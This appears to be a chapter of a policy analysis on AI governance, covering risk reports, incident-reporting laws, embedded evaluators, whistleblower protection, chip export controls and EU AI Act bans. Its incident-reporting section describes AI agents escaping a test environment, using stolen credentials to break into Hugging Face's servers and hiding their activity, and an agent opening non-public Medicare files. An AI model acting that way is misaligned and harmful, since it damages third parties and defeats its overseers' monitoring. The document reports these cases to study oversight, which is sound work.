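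What outsiders learn from Anthropic's voluntary risk reports can depend on which version they read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August 2026 report. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read both and concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the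 company's own early warning threshold.

The public version was still worth having. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the same blogger, thezvi, admits that he was wrong to doubt these reports, because Anthropic revealed a lot that it didn't have to, some of it alarming.

### Incident reports

Under SB 53, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert the authorities within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show they comply with the AI Act, allows 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

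In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that they wanted information they needed for a task. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July and told the public that month. A 72-hour reporting deadline would have fallen on 23 July and SB 53's deadline on 4 August, so neither would have brought the news forward by much.

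SB 53 might not have required a report. Its definition of a critical safety incident covers catastrophic harm, as well as death or injury caused by stolen weights or by a model out of control. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and the developer wasn't running a test designed to provoke it. The agents tried to hide their activity, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI's lawyers could have argued that there was no prospect of a catastrophe, while its critics could have argued that the clause was meant for cases like a swarm of agents hiding its activity.

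A legal duty could have made more difference to how much officials learned. The detailed account of the attack came out in late August, after OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records. If OpenAI had refused, officials would have needed a legal right to see those records.

The other incident began in June, when an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. A 72-hour limit would have expired by 3 September, at least a week before the company reported. A 15-day limit would have expired between 16 August and 15 September, depending on when in August OpenAI found out, so the company might have met it. But under the American laws, developers report to state agencies, and those laws don't require the agencies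 to warn a foreign government. A law requiring developers to notify the owner of the affected system would have been more useful to Australia.

No deadline of this kind would have shortened the delay between June and August, because the time limit starts when the company discovers the incident. That delay was probably the more harmful one. If OpenAI had noticed in June that an agent was opening files it wasn't authorized to open, it would have had a warning weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

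Lawmakers could instead require developers to look for incidents, for example by logging every connection an agent makes to an outside system and reviewing the logs within a week. Officials could enforce this without deciding how dangerous the agents are. But the review would need good monitoring software. METR counted more than 70,000 messages and files that agents exchanged around the Hugging Face attack, and one person reading them at a rate of one a minute would need about 29 working weeks.

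Many warning signs are also too minor to trigger a reporting duty. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of SB 53 with the AI Act by Gomez and others, who found no duty to report near misses and no way to add up related incidents that each fall below the threshold. Yet the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 cases in ten evaluation runs in which agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. An official who received reports of all 19 might see a pattern that no single case revealed.

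### Requests and inspections

Binding requests for information let officials ask questions that lawmakers didn't think of when they wrote a statute's reporting requirements. The AI Act lets the European Commission require developers of general-purpose models to supply documents and any other information it needs to check compliance. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers that refuse or give incomplete or misleading answers, just as it can for breaches of their other duties under the Act. If the answers aren't enough, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can demand access to the source code.

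The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, can order companies to answer written questions even when it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. In September 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies about companion chatbots. A year later, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. It didn't need a new AI statute to do so.

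Congress can also question executives under oath, and the president cannot veto a hearing. The research and careers organisation 80,000 Hours suggests that members ask which models the largest developers are training now and how much compute they are using. It also suggests asking whether any company has kept a safety test result secret because it was too embarrassing. That question is valuable because a company is unlikely to disclose such a result in its own summary.

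Kwon and Casper point out that regulators of nuclear plants and new drugs see a company's data from an early stage. Under most AI rules, however, the main duties begin only when a company releases a system.

### Evaluators inside the company

So far, the closest thing to a resident inspector at an AI company is a private arrangement. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that a team from METR had begun work with employee-level access. Under the terms reported in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except for customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but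 it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly dispute these as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

Other evaluators get less. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

Anthropic likens the scheme to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs finds the comparison unflattering. He argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get whole teams of examiners, while six people at a frontier developer will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. Bank examiners also have legal authority, and a bank can't choose or dismiss them, whereas Anthropic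 chose METR and could end the arrangement. METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, which makes it more independent than a hired auditor, but it still needs the company's cooperation.

OpenAI's version shows how much the terms can vary when companies set them. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September to match Anthropic's commitment. On 16 November the company signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a critical account by thezvi, describes short projects with an agreed scope. METR's first assessment covers a single large training run. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, but it can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. None of the projects checks whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments.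 The projects may still find something important, and OpenAI has described them as a first phase.

Redactions limited what the public could learn from a separate METR review at Anthropic, which lasted about 11 weeks and ended in late October. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the reviewers' work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and would have shown other developers how to go faster.

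That is a serious reason not to publish the evidence, but a much weaker reason to keep it from a regulator. Officials at tax authorities and drug regulators routinely read trade secrets and face penalties if they leak them. A statute could let a company redact the public report but require it to give officials the full version. It could also decide who appoints the evaluators. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes including embedded evaluators in federal legislation, which would at least stop companies from withdrawing access when the findings became awkward.

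### Employees who speak up

All of these powers depend on companies telling the truth, and often only employees know when a company doesn't. SB 53 protects staff at frontier developers who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not retaliate against them for reporting a specific and substantial danger, or a violation of the Act, to California's attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Kwon and Casper found no whistleblower protection in the RAISE Act.

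Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he says the one reason OpenAI gave him, orally, was how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. He believes he was really fired for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. OpenAI denies that the firings were related to safety concerns and says the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information.

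Even if Korbak is right, SB 53 might not protect everything he did. It might cover his warnings to managers, but it probably doesn't cover his conversations with METR, because an outside nonprofit isn't among the recipients it lists. A legislature that wants evaluators inside companies could close this gap by adding those evaluators to the list. Courts could apply the wider rule without any progress in AI evaluation, since they decide retaliation cases using emails, dates and personnel files.

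### What companies don't measure

Officials still need technical tools to learn something that the company itself doesn't know. A developer that has never tested whether its model can help design a pathogen can truthfully report that it has no evidence of danger. The 2023 order's temporary rule had this weakness because it covered only tests that companies had chosen to run.

If a bad test result triggers a costly duty, a developer also has a reason not to test, like the companies in Coglianese and Lazer's model. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by tying reports to dates or events, such as the end of a training run, and by listing tests that every covered developer must run. The list would omit dangers that nobody yet knows how to test for, but developers couldn't avoid reporting by choosing not to test.

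Governments know least about how companies use AI models internally. A company can use a model for its own research long before releasing it, often without the safeguards it would add for the public. METR's review found that three unreleased models were behind much of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that they finished training between July and October 2026. Customers and outside researchers could not check them for faults.

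Kwon and Casper find gaps in how each law they studied deals with internal use. The Senate bill could be enforced only against systems a company releases. The AI Act appears to cover systems a company puts into service for its own use, but exempts those it builds solely for scientific research, and a company might claim that exemption for an AI research assistant. SB 53 and the RAISE Act mention internal use, but they leave key terms such as "extensively" undefined and don't specify which changes to a model require a new disclosure before the next quarterly summary. An internal model can change every week, so a summary might describe a version no longer in use.

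Part of this is a drafting problem. A law could require companies to submit a monthly list of every model above a certain size that they use internally, what they use each one for, and whether it can start training runs or change code without approval. Their engineers already know these facts. Amodei's outline goes further and would require companies to assess risks before they train advanced models or deploy them internally (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026). The quality of those assessments would depend on the evaluations behind them.

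Officials must also understand the information they receive. Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Benchmark scores had been rising about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 (uncertainty range 1.5 to 2.8). The figures measure different things, and an inexperienced official could easily mistake the first for the speed of AI progress. Even with weeks of access, METR's specialists were uncertain how to interpret much of the evidence, as were Anthropic's researchers. Few governments are better placed to interpret it. Schwab and colleagues mapped governance bodies in 20 jurisdictions without a frontier developer and found that four in five had mandates older than general-purpose AI.

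### Whether disclosure restrains anyone

A developer can report that a system is dangerous and keep building it. Schwab and colleagues found that almost none of the AI evaluation bodies in their sample had the power to act on their findings. The blogger thezvi makes a similar complaint about mandatory risk reports. He thinks a company could game them fairly easily and that, at best, outsiders would notice.

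Disclosure has sometimes changed behaviour by itself. A 1986 US law made factories publish how much of each listed toxic chemical they released, without limiting the amount. By the Environmental Protection Agency's count, releases of the chemicals that stayed on the list fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999. Some of the decline came from other laws and from changes in how companies estimated their releases, but neighbours and investors had also begun to compare factories. They could do so because the law gave them a common unit, the pound, whereas two AI developers' descriptions of catastrophic risk are much harder to compare.

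Information can also lead to restraint by building political support for it. According to 80,000 Hours, the Hugging Face attack and an Anthropic researcher's resignation did more than anything else to build support in Congress for action on AI. No reporting law made either event public. A duty to report would make such news depend less on a victim's announcement or an employee's conscience, though legislators would still have to respond to it.

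Lawmakers who don't want to wait for that response could add a restriction that doesn't depend on a finding of danger. A company that missed a reporting deadline, gave false answers or shut out an evaluator could not start new training runs until it complied. Officials would only have to prove that the information was missing or false. This would give companies a strong reason to be open, but a company that disclosed everything could continue with a dangerous project.

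## Export controls keyed to chip performance

American officials can't question developers in Beijing as they can those in California, so the United States relies mainly on export controls to restrain Chinese developers. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires a licence to send chips above a stated performance to China and certain other countries. This process doesn't involve evaluating any models. Since 2022, companies have been getting around the controls by designing chips that fall below the threshold, smuggling restricted chips and renting access to them. The record therefore shows how well chip performance works as a proxy when companies try to avoid the rules.

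### How the rule measures a chip

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines the main metric, total processing performance (TPP). In effect it is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works on:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

A data-centre chip needs a licence if its total processing performance (TPP) is 4,800 or more. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers reaches the threshold (300 × 16 = 4,800), and so does one that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. The exporter must use whichever format gives the highest result.

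Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824, more than three times the threshold. Nvidia also advertises twice that speed, but that figure assumes the chip can skip some zeros, and the rule excludes speed gained this way. The H20, which Nvidia made for Chinese customers, performs about 148 trillion operations per second, so its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368, less than half the threshold.

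Anyone can do this calculation from the manufacturer's published figures. The threshold seems to be based on an existing product rather than a study of danger. Nvidia's A100, a standard AI chip when BIS first set the number in 2022, has a TPP of 4,992.

### Chips designed to fit the limits

The first rule, of October 2022, applied only to chips that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, the A100's speed. A slow connection makes a chip less useful for training large models. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its connection slowed to 400 gigabytes per second, and then the H800, a similarly slowed H100. Both kept their full processing speed on 16-bit numbers. In August 2023 the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese internet companies had ordered $5 billion worth of Nvidia's chips.

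DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in about two months. Its engineers reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage communication, according to the V3 technical report. The slow connections between chips made training slower and harder but didn't stop it. V3 is better evidence about the 2022 rule than about the controls as a whole, since Nvidia could legally sell H800s to China until late 2023. Many people nonetheless took the model's release in December 2024 as proof that the controls had failed.

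In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test and added a limit on performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without this limit, a manufacturer could avoid the controls by splitting one powerful chip into several small ones. A data-centre chip needs a licence if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92. If Nvidia cut an H100 into seven equal pieces, each would have a TPP of about 2,260 and the same density as the whole chip, 19.4, so each would still need a licence. Ten pieces would each have a TPP just below 1,600 and would not need a licence under this rule, but the buyer would have to connect ten times as many chips.

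A second tier covers data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Connection speed (GB per second) | Licence for China, 2022 rule | Licence for China, 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | Required | Required |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | Not required | Required |
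| H100 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 900 | Required | Required |
| H800 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 400 | Not required | Required |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | Not yet on sale | Not required |

The H20 falls just below both limits in the second tier. To stay under them, Nvidia had to cut processing speed by 85 per cent from the H100's, so the 2023 rule changed what the company sold far more than the 2022 rule had.

Buyers could still combine weaker chips. About 6.7 H20s match the processing speed of one H100. In 2024 the research firm SemiAnalysis expected Nvidia to sell about a million H20s in China that year. Together they would match the processing speed of some 150,000 H100s, though the H20s would take more space and electricity.

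### What TPP leaves out

TPP ignores memory speed, which often limits how fast a chip can run a trained model. The chip has to read the model's parameters from memory to produce each token. Suppose the parameters take up 35 gigabytes. An H100 reads about 3,350 gigabytes per second, so it can produce at most 96 tokens per second for a single user. An H20 reads about 4,000 and can produce at most 114, although its TPP is less than a sixth of the H100's. Processing speed matters more when a chip serves many users at once. But memory speed became more important after BIS settled on TPP, because reasoning models and reinforcement learning involve generating a lot of text.

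In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 and any chip that matched its memory or connection speed. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion. In July officials said they would grant the licences after all, although the chip had not changed. In August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales in China.

### From a numerical limit to case-by-case licences

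In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended licensing for advanced chips to the whole world and sorted countries into tiers. Most countries would have been allowed 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. The rule would also have controlled exports of some model weights. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) recounts that, after protests from industry and allies, BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally rescinded most of it only in November 2026.

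In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has the H100's processing speed but faster memory, and BIS had presumed that it would deny licences for such sales. A rule published on 15 January 2026 replaced this presumption with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second (Federal Register, 2026).

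These limits are also set around particular products, and the rule's examples are the H200 and AMD's MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,900. According to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026), the H200 was roughly 18 months behind Nvidia's best chips. Unlike a cap on training compute, a limit meant to preserve a lead can rise as the leader's own chips improve.

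An exporter must certify that its shipments to China will not exceed half of what it ships to US customers, and that they will not delay American orders. The buyer must screen remote users of the chips. An independent American laboratory must test the speed and memory of a sample from each shipment, but it does not test any model.

Case-by-case review gives officials more discretion than a presumption of denial. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who said that BIS head Jeffrey Kessler had pressed staff to speed up approvals.

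Chinese restrictions turned out to be a bigger obstacle to H200 sales than American licensing. In May 2026 ten Chinese companies had US permission to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but they held back after guidance from Beijing, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. In July Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived, Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*. China approved the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, in August. By November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, and about 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong for Chinese import approval, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*.

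On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping these chips, without explaining why. In the previous quarter it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H100's generation to China. That figure is hard to reconcile with the reported stockpile of 600,000 chips, because it would mean a price of $4,000 each, about an eighth of what an H100 cost in 2025. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the chips as sales or the reported stockpile is too large. Either way, Beijing's import policy explains much of the shortage of H200s in China, so the shortage is weak evidence that American controls work.

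### Smuggled chips and location checks

Officials can state a chip's total processing performance (TPP) exactly and still not know where the chip is. Ansari points out that the controls depend on someone being able to check who is using a chip after its sale and detect diversion through third countries, but don't provide a way to do either.

The best-known estimate of smuggling comes from a June 2025 report by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is so wide because they had to rely on press reports and other indirect evidence. If most of the chips were comparable to the H100, 140,000 of them would have close to the combined computing power of the million H20s that Nvidia was expected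 to sell legally that year.

Prosecutors have proved much less. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. That is roughly 5,000 chips at 2025 prices, or less than 4 per cent of the median estimate for a single year. Members of the network had relabelled the chips with a fake company's name.

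Published models may provide another kind of evidence. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* describes research that found numerical "fingerprints" in the weights of leading Chinese models, suggesting that their developers had trained them on Blackwell chips, a newer generation that the United States bars from China. Even if the method is reliable, it can't show whether the chips were in China, because a developer could have rented them abroad.

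Chinese designers can also get advanced chips made to order. In 2024 analysts found a processor made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC inside one of Huawei's AI chips, apparently obtained through another Chinese company, although American rules barred TSMC from supplying Huawei. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) now requires chip factories and packaging companies to presume that an advanced processor from an unapproved designer is a controlled data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise. This puts the burden of proof on companies that can inspect the design and question the customer.

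Location checks would help with chips that have already left the factory. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would require exporters to build location verification into controlled chips. The usual method is to time a chip's replies to a trusted server. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a round trip takes more than 17 milliseconds even at the speed of light. If a chip replies to a Singapore server within 10 milliseconds, it can't be in Shenzhen. A slow reply is less informative because the chip may have moved or the network may be busy. A smuggler can also disconnect the chip, but officials would then have a list of chips that have stopped responding, which they lack now.

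Location checks need a secret key that nobody can copy out of the chip. Otherwise, a smuggler could put the key on a computer in Singapore, which would respond in the chip's place. Nvidia developed location software in late 2025, but it was optional, and smugglers would not use it. Chinese officials had summoned the company that July to explain alleged back doors in its H20 chip, so compulsory location checks might reduce legal sales as well as smuggling.

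### Renting chips abroad

A location check can confirm that a chip is still in Malaysia while a company in Beijing uses it over the internet. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of AI chips after the United States tightened its controls on China. Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could apparently rent time on them there. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its rules, because the provider sent the customer no hardware, software or technology.

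A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 reverses that position. Anyone exporting or transferring controlled chips needs a licence if they know a data centre will use them to give companies based in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than 12 million TPP, or about 758 H100s. The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that work as one. It also covers a later change of use, so an operator abroad may need American permission to take on a Chinese customer. BIS added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned buyers.

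At 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second each, 758 H100s would take about four months to repeat DeepSeek's V3 training run and more than ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough computing power to train modest models without a licence. It cannot rent enough for a frontier training run unless it can combine data centres without officials noticing.

Enforcement relies on paperwork. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters must keep records of how a data centre checks its customers' ownership and treat a refusal to give enough information as a warning sign. Such checks work better against a large Chinese company's known subsidiary than against a shell company with a hired director. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the rule exempts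 commercial recommender systems, which suggest products or videos. To police that exemption, officials have to know what the chips are computing, which brings back the problem of verifying workloads.

The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. BIS claims that renting chips to Chinese companies was already illegal under its 2023 rule, although its earlier advice implied otherwise and it had supported a bill to give it authority over such rentals. Data centres that already serve these companies have until mid-February 2027 to obtain licences. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January.

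### Copied and imitated models

Chip controls don't stop anyone from obtaining a model that already exists. A Chinese developer can download any American model with published weights, and a thief can copy unpublished ones. 80,000 Hours considers it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing weights from American companies, though it offers no direct evidence. The diffusion rule would have restricted legal exports of some unpublished weights, but BIS rescinded the rule.

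Developers can also train their own models on an American model's answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The accusation comes from a competitor, but it shows how little hardware such copying needs. To detect it, an American developer has to distinguish systematic copying from ordinary heavy use, a technical problem that limits on chip speed don't solve.

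### Time bought or substitution

Chinese developers' own statements are some of the best evidence that the controls restrict them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In a December 2025 technical paper, DeepSeek attributed its V3.2 model's narrower general knowledge partly to using less training compute than leading closed models. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the November 2026 rule "sets everyone back in China". Executives who want looser controls have a reason to complain, but DeepSeek's remark about V3.2 explains a particular weakness, so it is harder to dismiss as lobbying.

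Measures of the gap between American and Chinese models differ. The research group Epoch AI combined many benchmarks into one index and compared when American and Chinese models first reached the same score. In January 2026 it found that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. Stanford's AI Index for 2025 used a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The best American model's lead there fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. Voters mostly ask questions that many models can answer well, so Epoch's method is probably better at separating the strongest models.

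Neither measure isolates the effect of the controls. A steady seven-month gap could mean the controls prevented China from catching up, or that they made little difference. Imitation also complicates the comparison, because a developer that copies American models can score well despite a severe chip shortage.

Critics reply that the controls gave China's chip industry a protected market. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, argues that Chinese-made chips had already taken over much of the market by the time the first H200s arrived. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 per cent to zero, though he was lobbying for permission to sell more. Beijing has refused to admit hundreds of thousands of H200s, which suggests that it now values independence above the computing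 power they would add.

China was trying to replace foreign chips long before the 2022 export controls. Its Made in China 2025 programme, announced in 2015, set targets for doing so. Its manufacturers have struggled to produce enough, partly because the United States and its allies restrict the machines that make advanced chips. Kessler estimated in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. The controls probably reduced China's computing power in the short run, but also strengthened its incentive to build a domestic chip industry that could make the controls less effective later. Which effect matters more depends on when the most dangerous AI systems arrive. A delay of several months matters a lot if they arrive before Chinese factories catch up, and much less if they arrive afterwards.

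### A rival's capability and safety at home

The stated purpose of the 2023 rule is to keep China from using advanced chips to modernise its military. The rule does not limit what American developers may train, and the H200 rule protects American buyers from shortages. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November 2026 rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia replied that its overall revenue would not fall because it had a backlog of other orders. If so, the rule will move chips from one set of developers to another without reducing the total.

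A lead over China could still make caution easier. American developers who worry about a Chinese competitor overtaking them have less reason to hurry if that competitor is short of chips, but the controls do not require them to slow down. 80,000 Hours argues that tighter controls and stronger action against smuggling would also improve the American bargaining position on any AI treaty. They could have the opposite effect if they convince Beijing that the United States wants only to stay ahead. China's commerce ministry responded to the November rule by promising countermeasures. Foreign inspectors would also find it harder to count chips that China makes for itself.

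## Bans on particular uses of AI

When a law bans a particular use of AI, such as guessing employees' moods from their faces, a court examines what the defendant did, and the model's size and general abilities hardly matter. Export controls, by contrast, restrict computing power regardless of how the buyer uses it.

The best-known bans are in Article 5 of the EU's AI Act and took effect on 2 February 2025. Since August 2025, companies that break them have risked fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to follow in August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, because the technical standards and many national authorities were not ready. According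 to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Commission had wanted these duties to start only after it confirmed that the standards were available, but the Parliament and the Council insisted on fixed dates.

Pouget was right to fear that the standards for the high-risk duties would be late. The bans could start anyway, because a company can obey most of them by not doing what they prohibit.

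### What an authority has to prove

The original Article 5 contains eight prohibitions, and the Digital Omnibus adds two more from 2 December 2026. The ten prohibitions require quite different kinds of evidence.

| Banned practice | What an authority has to establish | Evidence beyond the defendant's conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Scraping faces indiscriminately to build a recognition database | An AI tool collected them without a specific target | None |
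| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Someone used biometric data to do it | None, unless the user claims a medical or safety purpose |
| Inferring race, politics, religion or sexuality from biometric data | Someone used a system to sort individuals this way | None |
| Live facial recognition by police in public places | Police used it outside the permitted purposes or without authorisation | A view on whether the search was necessary |
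| Social scoring | The score led to bad treatment in an unrelated setting, or to treatment out of proportion to the behaviour | Sometimes a view on what was proportionate |
| Predicting crime solely from a person's profile or personality | No human assessment rested on verifiable facts | A view on how much the human contributed |
| Manipulating people, or exploiting age, disability or poverty | The system distorted behaviour, or aimed to, and significant harm was likely | Effects on people |
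| Making intimate images without consent, or child sexual abuse material | The user meant to make them, or the provider sold a system that was built for it or poorly protected | Often a judgement of safeguards |

The ban on emotion recognition shows how much a court can decide by looking at conduct. Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025) explains that the ban covers only inferences from biometric data, which includes typing patterns, facial expressions and posture. The ban applies from recruitment to dismissal, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*.

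The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) address harder cases, such as call centres, which may analyse their customers' voices for anger but not their employees'. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices Part II* adds that software may infer emotions from written text, or detect that a pilot is tired, since fatigue is a physical state. Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses* gives the example that employers may use a camera to detect that a worker is smiling but not to infer that she is happy. HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces* reports that employers may also use emotion recognition tools for personal training if they keep the results from human resources staff.

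These distinctions are subtle, but an investigator can settle them with contracts, software settings and testimony. If one program monitors both sides of a call, the investigator should be able to tell from its logs whose feelings it scored, and does not need to establish whether the scores were correct. The Act's preamble gives the weak scientific basis of emotion recognition as a reason for restricting it, so here the technology's immaturity counted in favour of a ban.

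The ban on social scoring is slightly harder to apply. *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the example of a welfare agency that estimates the probability of benefit fraud from unrelated data such as ethnic origin. The agency's records would show which data it used. But the Act also bans treatment that is "unjustified or disproportionate" to someone's behaviour, and two judges might disagree about whether a missed appointment justifies a fraud investigation. Better evaluations of the model would not resolve that disagreement, because it is about fairness.

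The European Commission's guidelines are some evidence that bans on uses are not simple. They run to well over 100 pages, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, and the law firm Freshfields stresses that companies have to assess each case individually. The guidelines came out two days after the bans took effect, and they do not bind the courts, according to Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*. In Kaplow's terms, Article 5 mixes rules with standards, and companies had to follow both before they knew how officials would interpret them.

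### Decisions that a machine makes alone

The ban on predicting crime applies when police rely "solely" on profiling or personality traits. A police force could try to avoid it by having an officer approve each prediction. California's 2026 ban on dismissals decided by AI alone raises the same problem, since an employer can ask a manager to click "confirm".

Courts have judged whether people were meaningfully involved in automated decisions without testing any software. EU data protection law already gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions that are fully automated. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied it to drivers whom Uber had removed from its app for alleged fraud, and found that the company's human reviewers had little more than a symbolic role. The evidence concerned who reviewed the cases and what they could change. Suppose a manager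 approves 600 dismissals in an eight-hour day, which leaves 48 seconds for each. If she has never overruled the system, a judge can conclude that her review is only a formality.

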